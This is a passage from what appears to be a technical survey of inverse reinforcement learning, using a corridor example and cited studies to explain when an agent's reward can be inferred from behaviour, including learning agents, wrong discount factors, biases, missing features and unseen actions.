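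Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this is a general limitation. To guarantee good behaviour under arbitrary new transitions and constraints, the observer must know the true reward up to a constant. They also show that a constraint can mislead an observer, because an agent that has to keep some quantity below a limit behaves like an unconstrained agent that dislikes that quantity. If somebody lifts the limit, the apparent dislike disappears, but the reward the observer inferred still contains it.

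Economists have a similar reason to look for the true reward. Rolland and colleagues point out that to predict how a tax on trades would affect a market, an observer has to know what investors want from trading, not just how they trade now.

Helping the agent is harder than predicting its choices, even when the corridor stays the same. Suppose the observer can lift the agent out of cell B before it reaches the pellet. Under weights of (−0.8, −2.2), moving into the goal is worth −3, so the observer would conclude that lifting the agent out spares it a loss of 3. In fact, the agent would lose a move worth 9. The observer could not have detected this error from the record, because these weights and the agent's real ones predict the same choices with the same probabilities.

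Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this kind of failure in a simulated kitchen. Three chefs work in pairs, and each values cooking, delivering or both. All of them are selfish or slightly spiteful. After watching 1,000 shifts, the observer replaces one chef with an AI partner that acts on the chefs' inferred rewards, with any level of altruism the experimenters choose. They measured how far the remaining chef's results differed from those with a partner that knew the true rewards:

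| Method | Error in altruism | Error in the chefs' own rewards | Error in the remaining chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villin and Dimitrakakis, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying actions | – | – | 0.548 |

With records of all three pairs, the AI partner behaved almost as if it knew the true rewards, although it had seen no altruistic behaviour to copy. When the experimenters made the partner that used MAMQL's rewards more altruistic, the chef working with it did no better and sometimes did worse.

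## Whether the observed agent acts on a consistent value function

A normalisation can identify the right reward only if the agent's values satisfy a Bellman equation and the observer uses the same one. The other views also need this, because subtracting γV(s′) from Q(s,a) leaves the reward only if the agent's Q(s,a) equals the reward plus the same γV(s′), and successor features have the equation built in. An agent that is still learning doesn't meet this condition yet, and an agent with systematic biases may never meet it.

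### An agent that is still learning

Q-learning is the form of temporal-difference learning that uses the highest action value in the next state as V(s′). Suppose the observer somehow knows a Q-learner's current values exactly. For a step with reward r, the learner's own temporal-difference error is δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), so the observer computes

y = Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′) = r − δ

The implied reward is the true reward minus the learner's current temporal-difference error. It is right on average only when the learner has nothing left to learn from that step.

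Suppose a learner in the corridor has learned that Q(B, forward) is 9 but still estimates zero for both actions in A. When it steps from A to B, the implied reward is 0 − 0.9 × 9 = −8.1. The true reward is −1, and the difference of 7.1 is the learner's own error on this step. A regression on the two forward moves returns weights of (17.1, −8.1) and fits them perfectly, so the observer has no sign of the mistake. If the learner moves its estimate halfway to the target each time, the mistake halves with every repetition, and after five updates the implied reward is −1.22.

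Averaging over the whole training period doesn't remove the bias. A learner whose initial values are too low has mostly positive errors, so the observer underestimates its rewards. If the initial values are too high, the observer overestimates them.

An observer that could see the agent's values change could correct this mistake. Q(A, forward) rises from 0 to 3.55 after the first step, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the temporal-difference error is 7.1. Adding this error to the inferred reward of −8.1 gives the correct reward of −1. In practice the observer sees only the agent's choices, but these also change during learning.

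### Inferring the reward from the agent's improvement

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob watching Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob doesn't speak their language, but he sees which moves Alice gives up and which she adopts. He might work out the aim of the game and end up playing better than she does.

Their model of a learner is soft policy improvement. The learner has a policy π₁ and works out the value of each action if it continues with π₁ afterwards, including a bonus for randomness. It then switches to a policy π₂ that chooses by the soft-optimal rule on those values. So τ log π₂(a|s), where τ is the temperature, equals the action value under π₁ plus an unknown offset for each state. Substituting this into the Bellman equation for π₁ gives

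R̄(s,a) = τ log π₂(a|s) + γτ E[KL(π₁‖π₂)]

where KL(π₁‖π₂) is the average of log(π₁/π₂) in the next state over the actions that π₁ takes. It is zero if the two policies agree there. R̄ equals the true reward up to shaping.

Suppose the corridor agent has a temperature of 1, starts by going forward half the time, and makes one such improvement. It now goes forward 91% of the time from B and 87% from A. If the observer knows that a step is worth −1, the formula gives the correct pellet weight of 10. An observer that also knew this but mistook the improved policy for the finished one would infer 15. The learner's values are calculated as if it will keep staying put half the time, so staying looks worse to it than it would to a finished agent.

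Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small grid with both policies known exactly. An agent trained on the recovered reward reached the best possible score, 5.68, although the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72. Since the true reward depended only on the state, they could also strip out the shaping, and recovered the reward up to a small constant. They then gave the observer only 1,000 recorded moves per update and a wrong temperature, 0.7 instead of 0.3:

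| How the learner improved | Updates seen | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the four learners. It did worse than the Q-learner, but the difference is within the spread between runs. On simulated robots, scores were scaled so that the learner's first observed policy got 0 and its last got 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three tasks but −0.99 on Hopper, even though it started from a copy of the learner's last policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the method wrongly assigned reward to lying on the ground because the robot often falls over early in training.

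A learner's policy doesn't always improve, however. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that the learner adjusts its policy parameters θ in the direction that increases its expected reward. With a linear reward, one update is

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = αₜ ∇ψ(θₜ) w

where αₜ is the learning rate, ψ(θ) is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy, and ∇ψ records how each parameter affects each total. Only w is unknown if the observer knows the learning rates. Finding it is again a least squares regression, with changes in the policy in place of implied rewards and no value function at all. Their algorithm, LOGEL, also estimates the policy parameters and learning rates when the observer has only trajectories.

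This regression still can't determine the corridor weights. Weights of (9, 1) give every policy there the same value, so the updates can't be used to identify them, and the matrix the observer has to invert is singular. If the learning rates are unknown, the regression can't determine the scale of the weights either, because doubling the weights and halving the rates predicts the same updates.

In a grid with five regions, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0 to the learner, Ramponi and colleagues found that one update was enough if the observer could estimate the gradient accurately. With only five short trajectories per policy, the observer needed several updates. Their method, LOGEL, recovered the weights (compared after rescaling) for a gradient learner and three other kinds of learner, including a Q-learner. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the gradient learner and needed more updates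 than LOGEL for the Q-learner. LOGEL also found a good reward for Hopper, but it used two hand-chosen features, the distance moved and the size of the action, while Jacq and colleagues' method had to train a neural network. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also copies the learner's changing policies, then trains a network on them to estimate the reward. It performed well on simple motion-planning problems.

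Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what any method could guarantee. They first assume only that the learner's average shortfall per step shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn which action is best but not how good the others are. Their proof uses a learner that always takes the same action. This learner has no shortfall whether only that action is rewarded or all actions are equally good.

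The observer can do better if the learner is soft-optimal with respect to estimates that converge to the true values. It can then match the action frequencies over the whole record, and its average error falls to zero, though this can be slow. If the corridor agent makes its first 100 choices in B at random and then chooses by its true values, the frequencies after 1,000 choices imply a gap of 1.61 instead of 1.9, and after 10,000 a gap of 1.87. When there are several states, the theorem applies to action values with a known sum in each state, so the observer still needs a normalisation before it can compute rewards.

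### A wrong discount factor

An agent that has finished learning may still discount the future differently from how the observer supposes. If the agent's discount factor is γ* and the observer uses γ, the implied reward averages

R(s,a) + (γ* − γ) E[V(s′)]

The error in the inferred reward is the difference between the assumed and true discount factors times the next state's value. An observer that knows the corridor agent's Q but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9 computes a reward of −1.45 for the step from A to B. One that assumes 0.7 computes 0.8 and concludes that the agent finds the step rewarding. Small mistakes in the discount factor matter more when values are large. If the next state is worth 200, an error of 0.01 changes the inferred reward by 2.

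Observers that also have to infer the values from choices do worse. The corridor agent's preference gap in B is (1 − γ)w₁ − γw₂ = 1.9. With the step weight correctly anchored at −1, an observer that assumes a discount of 0.95 infers a pellet weight of 19, and one that assumes 0.8 infers 5.5. Without an anchor, the observer that assumes 0.95 could settle on weights of (−38, −4), which also fit the gap in B exactly. But at the real discount, an agent with those weights would prefer staying in B forever, for a total of −40, to reaching the goal for −42.

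Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this is a general problem. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, if both rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in reverse. If shaping doesn't affect the assumed behaviour, no observer with a wrong discount can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between its inferred reward and the true one, however small its mistake. This is because an observer that assumes a discount of 0.95 can add c(s) − 0.95c(s′) to its inferred reward without changing the fit. At the agent's discount of 0.9, that is a shaping term plus a real reward of −0.05c(s′), which outweighs the rest of the reward if c is large enough.

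The theorem describes the worst case over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid it. The anchor in the corridor did limit the error, since the pellet weight doubled but kept its sign.

The corridor record also contains some evidence about the discount. With these two features, the preference gap in A is γ times the gap in B, so γ = 1.71/1.9 = 0.9. But given the same gap in B, an agent with a discount of 0.95 would go forward from A 85.9% of the time instead of 84.7%, so telling the two apart takes several thousand choices. Watching agents with very different discounts is more informative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) finds that this variety makes both the discounts and the shared reward easier to identify. It also notes that with wrong discounts, the rewards that reproduce the agents'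 behaviour may not include the true one.

Some agents, such as those that discount hyperbolically, don't fit any constant discount factor. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience, divides a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, a pellet is worth 12 and the steps towards it carry no reward. The agent values the pellet at 12 when it can eat it at once, at 6 one step earlier and at 4 two steps earlier. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 correctly infers a reward of 0 for the later step, but infers 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 for the earlier one. A factor of 2/3 gives the correct reward for the earlier step but −2 for the later one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that the main studies of what behaviour can identify about reward, including those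 by Cao and colleagues and by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, all assume a constant discount factor.

### Why behaviour can't separate bias from reward

An observer might hope to infer the agent's biases from its behaviour along with its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't allow this. They describe an agent as a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. Many pairs produce a corridor agent that always goes forward:

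| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best policy | 10 for the pellet, −1 for a step |
| Chooses the worst policy | −10 for the pellet, 1 for a step |
| Maximises only the immediate reward | 1 for going forward, 0 for staying |
| Goes forward whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

Any reward can explain any policy if the planner ignores the reward. The temporal-difference error can't rule out the second row either. If the agent always picks the worst action, the value of the next state is the minimum of its action values. The Bellman equation then holds with every sign reversed, so the regression returns (−10, 1) and leaves no errors.

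Watching the agent in new environments reduces the other ambiguities but may not reduce this one, because an agent that maximises a reward and one that minimises its negative behave identically everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if an observer acts on the agent's behalf without assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward.

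Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program already determines the policy, and a few extra lines turn a policy into one of the explanations in the last two rows of the table, so those explanations are close to the simplest possible. Reversing all the signs also takes only a few lines, so we can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite.

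Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. They support this with examples such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. A full account would have to specify, for instance, why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The formal results also depend on the programming language, since a contrived one could make the reasonable explanation the shortest. Still, the argument leaves an observer with no neutral way to infer the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

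### Which errors in the model of behaviour are tolerable

Any simple assumption about how a person plans will be somewhat wrong, so it matters which mistakes are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use two standards to judge this. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies the same way as the true reward.

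| Mistake by an observer that assumes soft-optimal choices | Same best policies? | Same ranking of policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Agent errs in some other way, but takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Wrong discount factor or transitions | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The ghost in the Pacman experiment belongs in the second row, because it makes every move sometimes and its preferred move most often. An observer that treated it as soft-optimal could recover its best policy while getting the size of every reward wrong. To do so, the observer would need a reward function flexible enough to reproduce the ghost's choice probabilities, and one built from a handful of features may not be. An observer that assumes perfectly optimal choices makes no allowance for suboptimal moves.

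A wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this to handle imperfect demonstrators. It assumes that one reward close to the true one explains the agent's behaviour in every environment, and finds that the learned reward then transfers about as well as the agent itself. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests inferring the temperature together with the action values. Since choices alone don't determine the temperature, the result would depend partly on prior beliefs about the size of the rewards.

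In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also find that small errors in the observed policy can produce the largest possible error in the reward. In the corridor, a soft-optimal agent with weights of (9.1, 1) would go forward from B 50.25% of the time, and one with weights of (8.9, 1) would do so 49.75% of the time. The two agents rank all policies in opposite order, but under either set of weights every policy is worth nearly the same, so mistaking one agent for the other would lose almost no value. The distance measure does not account for the size of these differences in value, so it assigns this mistake the largest possible error.

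Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, agree that someone could construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they are more hopeful overall. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving that model would improve the inference. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and Bhatia assume a unique best-fitting reward and measure the plain distance between rewards, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite order. The corridor supports the first objection, since no single reward fits best there until the observer adds an anchor.

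### Learning the biases, or only limiting them

*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that biased behaviour sometimes reveals more about the reward than rational behaviour does, provided the observer models the bias correctly. Wrongly assuming soft-optimal choices harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. An observer that assumes soft-optimal choices concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

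Observers can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who can't evaluate a cheaper product on its merits and buys one in flashy packaging, leading a robot to conclude that the shopper likes the packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot learns the opposite of what they want. Other mistakes about the options do much less harm, so a designer could deliberately err in the safer direction.

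Another approach is to learn the bias from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) simulates five kinds of biased demonstrator and scores each method by how much true reward an agent gets by acting on the reward the method inferred. Learning a model of the demonstrator did better overall than assuming either optimal or soft-optimal choices. Each assumption failed when it was wrong about whether the demonstrator was noisy. The test was easy, though, because any demonstrator that eventually reaches the best location reveals where it is. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to predict rewards directly from flawed behaviour. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because supervised training needs examples with known rewards, and the observer has to assume that the new agent's flaws are similar to those in the examples.

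Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling the bias. The observer specifies only how far each agent may fall short of the best possible result, and keeps every reward consistent with that limit. Each additional agent can shrink this set of rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied agents can reveal which rewards make the best policy optimal, even if none of the agents is close to optimal. They also construct cases where two standard methods, one based on soft-optimal choices and one on rankings, never identify those rewards.

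Suppose the corridor agent stays in B one time in five by accident. It then loses 0.46 compared with always going forward. If the observer declares a limit of 0.5, the weights must satisfy

−0.51 ≤ w₁ − 9w₂ ≤ 20.5

The true figure is 19. An agent that never made mistakes would give no upper bound, but this agent's accidents would lose it more than 0.5 if it cared much more about the pellet. The set still includes a reward of zero everywhere and every multiple of (9, 1), so the observer needs a normalisation as before. The observer also has to be right about the limit, because declaring 0.1 would lower the upper bound to 4.1 and exclude the agent's real weights.

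## Whether the features and the observations are sufficient

The regression can return the wrong weights even if the observed agent acts on a consistent value function and the observer knows that function exactly. This can happen because the observer chose the features, and its record covers only some states and actions.

### A cause of reward missing from the list

Let g be a feature that the agent values at u per occurrence and that the observer left out. If Q is correct and every outcome is certain, the column of implied rewards is y = Fw + ug, so the regression returns

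(FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀy = w + u(FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀg

The last term, the bias, is u times the weights the observer would get by regressing the missing feature on the listed ones. The observer therefore attributes the missing reward to the listed features that best predict the missing feature. A longer record of the same kind doesn't reduce this bias.

Suppose a button lies at the entrance to the corridor's goal in three out of four episodes, and stepping on it is worth 4 to the agent. Entering the goal then has an implied reward of 13 with the button and 9 without it. An observer whose only features are pellets and steps gets weights of (13, −1) from the forward moves. The pellet's weight includes three quarters of the button's value, and errors of 1 and 3 remain on the moves into the goal. If the button were there in every episode, the weights would be (14, −1) and no errors would remain.

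A missing feature can also bias the weight of a feature that never occurs with it. If the button is between A and B instead, in every episode, the step from A has an implied reward of 3, the move into the goal still has 9, and the regression on these two moves returns (6, 3). The button has raised the step weight by 4, so the pellet weight has to fall by 4 to compensate. There are again no errors, but the observer can catch this mistake by working out that an agent with these weights would stay in the corridor for ever, collecting 3 per step.

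Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a wide range of causal estimates, an analyst can bound the bias by judging the most that the omitted variables could explain. In the first example, if an observer judges that unlisted causes add or subtract at most 4 on an average pellet step and nothing on other steps, it can conclude that the pellet weight lies between 9 and 17.

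If Q is inferred from the agent's choices, missing information can distort Q as well. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the record omits blood pressure, the doctors seem to prefer B but choose wrongly a quarter of the time. An observer that assumed soft-optimal choices with a temperature of 1 would infer that the value of B is log 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than that of A for every patient, when the doctors clearly prefer A for patients with low blood pressure and B for the rest.

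Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that economists' models allow for causes of choice that only the agent sees. The usual models treat these causes as independent noise at each choice. This doesn't suit blood pressure, which persists from one decision to the next and determines which treatment works.

### Features that occur together

Adding the button to the list helps only if the observer sometimes sees the button without the pellet or the pellet without the button. If the two always occur together, the observer can infer only that their weights add up to 14, and FᵀF has no inverse. Software that chooses the smallest weights that fit would give each a weight of 7.

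When two features almost always occur together, the matrix used to solve for their weights can be inverted, but the observations contain little information for separating those weights. Suppose the record has 1,000 moves into the goal, and the implied rewards contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the button's weight is 0.06 if the button is present in half of those moves, but 0.32 if it is missing from only ten. In the second case, a systematic error in Q on those ten moves would also go almost entirely into the estimate of the button's weight.

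Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study the same problem for an economist who infers a firm's profits from when it enters a market. If those profits depend on whether a rival is present, the economist needs to see the firm face several rival policies, at least three when there are two market states and one rival. Three policies under which the rival enters 50%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time meet this minimum but are almost useless. Liu and Lin prove that if the policies are ten times closer together, the economist needs about 100 times as much data, or 10,000 times as much for an effect that depends on two rivals jointly.

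This problem can be severe, as their airline data show. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters they examined, which left few without it for comparison. Even the most precisely measured effect of its presence on American Airlines' payoffs had an interval 52.7 units wide, compared with a range of 8.9 in observed behaviour. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

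A feature's weight also depends on how long the feature stays active. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 9 for opening a door, which then stays open, and nothing afterwards. A feature that is active only on the step when the door opens gets the correct weight, 9. If the feature also stays active on every later step, the regression averages the 9 with zeros, and the weight depends on the length of the recording. It is 0.9 if the recording covers ten active steps and 0.09 if it covers a hundred. The sympathy study's two door features differed in this way.

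Listing both features, opening the door and the door being open, solves the problem if Q is correct, but not if the observer sees only the agent's choices. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step after the opening, forever, is worth 9 at the moment of opening, the same as a single reward of 9 for opening the door. An agent that enjoys opening doors and one that enjoys open doors therefore behave identically as long as nothing can close the door.

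### When small errors are evidence

An observer that finds small temporal-difference errors may take them as a sign that its weights are right. With only the two forward moves of the corridor and two features, they mean nothing. Let the observer's values be a for going forward from A and b for going forward from B. The implied rewards are a − 0.9b and b, and the regression returns

step weight = a − 0.9b
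pellet weight = 1.9b − a

with no errors whatever a and b are. The true values of 7.1 and 9 give (10, −1). If the observer puts both values at 5, it gets (4.5, 0.5), and values of 0 and 10 give (19, −9). All three fit perfectly.

The errors can test whether the features are sufficient when the record contains more distinct transitions than fitted quantities. The fitted quantities are one weight for each independent feature and anything else the observer adjusted using the same record, such as the discount factor or the level of the values. If outcomes are certain, a thousand repetitions of one move count as one transition. If they are random, some error remains even with the right weights. With all four corridor moves recorded and Q fixed, the three moves without a pellet must have the same implied reward, which gives two conditions beyond those needed to fit the weights.

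Passing this test shows only that Q fits some reward built from these features. An observer that uses its own values also passes, no matter which agent it watches.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, find similar problems in forward learning, where the rewards are known. Value errors that affect both sides of the Bellman equation largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, values that are too high by 100 everywhere produce a Bellman error of only 1 per step. If the average absolute Bellman error is 1, the values may be wrong by anything from about 0.5 to 100 on average. If the record lacks a transition that matters, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the equation exactly on the recorded transitions. In their experiments, networks trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had smaller Bellman errors but less accurate values than networks trained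 with a fixed target.

A better check is to fit the weights on some transitions and predict the implied rewards of others. If the earlier observer that puts Q(A, forward) at 8.1 instead of 7.1 fits only the two forward moves, it gets weights of (9, 0) and no errors. These weights predict a reward of 0 for staying, but the implied rewards are −1 in B and −1.9 in A, which exposes the problem. The observer has to hold out transitions of a different kind from those it fits, since further copies of the forward moves would fit perfectly.

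Held-out transitions from the same corridor can't reveal the effect on reward of a button that always comes with the pellet, but transitions from a second layout can. In a corridor without the button, weights of (14, −1) predict a reward of 13 for entering the goal, while a correct Q for that corridor implies a reward of 9.

An observer without a reliable Q for the second layout can predict behaviour instead. In the longer corridor with an exit but no button, the true agent still walks up to seven moves for the pellet, while an agent with weights of (14, −1) would walk up to eight. Their behaviour differs only when the pellet is exactly eight moves away, so a test at any other distance would seem to confirm the wrong weights. The observer therefore has to work out where the competing explanations predict different behaviour before it chooses the test.

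Economists' predictions about new taxes could be tests of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car owners, estimated under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The model predicts what would happen if Denmark lowered that tax and raised the petrol tax. The prediction tests the inferred preferences only if Denmark makes the change.

### States and actions missing from the record

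The corridor regression recovered (10, −1) from forward moves alone because the features give staying and walking the same penalty. If staying had no penalty, the record of forward moves would not show it. Without features that relate unobserved actions to observed ones, far less can be inferred from the data.

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) ask which reward functions remain possible when some actions are never seen and the observer can't collect more data. They look for every reward function under which the agent's policy earns the highest possible total reward from the start. An earlier definition of this set also required the agent's choices to be best in states it never reaches, which an observer can't check from a partial record.

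Even the new set depends on where the unseen actions lead, so Lazzati and colleagues bound it between two others, which are the tightest bounds that can be learned from the data. The inner set contains the rewards that make the agent's policy optimal wherever those actions lead, and the outer set contains the rewards that make it optimal for at least one of the possibilities.

Suppose ringing a bell in A would give the corridor agent a reward of 0 instead of the usual −1, but the agent always goes forward. Ringing leads back to A, so it is worth 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.39, less than the 7.1 for going forward. An observer that has never seen anyone ring the bell can't rule out that ringing leads straight to B, in which case ringing would be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and going forward would be a mistake. The agent's true reward is therefore in the outer set but not in the inner one. If the record also includes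 a second visitor ringing the bell and staying in A, the true reward moves into the inner set.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that this is a general limit, which they call a "bitter lesson". If the record contains only the agent's own actions, then under every reward in the inner set, each of those actions earns at least as much immediately as any alternative. The observer can then be sure only of rewards that come close to restating the behaviour. If the agent gives up immediate reward for more reward later, its true reward lies outside the inner set.

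The guarantees assume episodes of fixed length, finitely many states, an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, and a second record from a policy that sometimes takes the agent's action in every state the agent visits. The amount of data needed also depends on how often the rarest event occurs. An observer needs about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a state that occurs in one episode in a thousand.

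One of their algorithms, PIRLO, widens the outer set and narrows the inner one to allow for sampling error. It can check any proposed reward and classify it as fitting, not fitting or undecided. They tried it on ten people driving in a motorway simulator:

| Proposed reward | Fits | Undecided | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| For doing whatever the driver did | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Against lane changes, a car in front and a blocked right lane | 0 | 6 | 4 |
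| The same with its signs reversed | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The check correctly rejected the absurd reward, but it could confirm only the reward that explains nothing. The four rejections of the sensible reward are hard to interpret because Lazzati and colleagues had reduced the recorded situations to 80 states, which made the drivers look more random than they were.

Observers may also miss parts of the agent's path or mistake something else for the agent. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) studies a robot that watches a worker sort onions while other people and objects get in the way. Adding up features over the visible steps leaves out whatever the worker does while hidden. The paper's method averages over the possible hidden steps, weighted by their probability under the current reward estimate, and then updates that estimate.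 In a small grid, treating every sensor reading as the agent's own made the error rise quickly as other sources were added. Estimating the source of each reading worked almost as well as knowing the true path, even with 13 other sources.

### Finding out that the list is wrong

An early approach to detecting a missing feature uses the apparent randomness of a person's behaviour. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot estimates how consistently a person's corrections follow any reward built from the robot's features. If the consistency falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. But the estimate would also be low if the robot's features were sufficient and the person was careless.

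Benac and colleagues instead measure how much information would have to be missing for the behaviour to look optimal. They first fit one reward to the whole record, with a penalty on temporal-difference errors, and hold it fixed. They then add a separate adjustment for each episode, keeping these adjustments as small as the agent's actions allow.

In a navigation task where a hidden signal indicated whether the agent should turn left or right, the shared reward predicted 67.9% of actions near the fork, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6%. The average adjustment was 1.2 with one hidden signal and 2.7 with two independent ones. In intensive-care records, the average adjustment was 13.7 when the method was given only the time, 13.6 when it was also given some uninformative measurements, and 5.6 when it was given everything recorded. The size of the adjustment therefore depends on whether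 the method has the information that matters for the decision, not on how many variables it has.

It also shows where in the record information is missing, though not what that information is. This interpretation depends on trusting the doctors. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that someone who trusted the data more could interpret the same result as a measure of medical error.

Sometimes the feature is on the list but the demonstrations give little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been busy keeping the cup upright. The paper's robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them, names those features and asks for new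 demonstrations.

In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations people gave without guidance, or after watching the robot's attempt, made it slightly worse. The experimenters always named the right feature, so the study did not test detection of that feature.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with questions about which of two movements the person prefers. Merker and colleagues warn that coincidences in the demonstrations give weight to irrelevant features. The robot therefore keeps its estimates for well-demonstrated features, starts over on neglected ones and pulls the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero, using a language model to determine which features are relevant. In simulation, this improved on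 standard questioning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people correct the list itself. When somebody says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a feature for distance to the laptop, widens it to all electronic devices and removes features that no longer matter. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The table compares this method, FLEX, with one that only adds features and one that starts with a long list and only removes them. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst:

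| Problem with the list | Only adding | Only removing | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is missing | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A feature is too narrow | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| A feature is irrelevant | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which fails for personal or unusual preferences, the ones an observer is least likely to have listed. It also ignores any information in a correction about the size of a weight, as in a request to stay "even further" from the laptop. Both FLEX and the questioning methods need someone who can answer, so an observer of mice can't use them.

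### What learned features gain and lose

An observer can also learn the features, or the whole reward, from data. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a learned reward did better than two methods that build rewards from separate features whenever one or more features were missing from the robot's initial list. The approach also works at large scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters, which improved route quality by 16–24%. No one could list that many considerations by hand or identify them from the fitted reward.

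Features that people teach one at a time are easier to interpret. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person teaches a feature by guiding the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. The feature then has a name, but the name may not match what the robot learned. If two inputs change together in every example, the robot may learn the wrong one.

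Writing the reward as code doesn't guarantee a readable explanation. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write reward functions as short programs. Its program for the Hopper robot gives a bonus when "feature 5" is positive and penalises positive values of features 0 and 1. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the features have no names. The comments in the program justify the bonuses by where the expert's states usually lie, which describes the expert's behaviour but doesn't explain its purpose.

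Learned features, like those in inverse temporal-difference learning, also weaken the residual test. A network flexible enough to give every recorded transition its own reward can fit any value function without error, just as two weights could fit the corridor's two forward moves. The observer then has to rely on transitions and layouts that were not in the training data.
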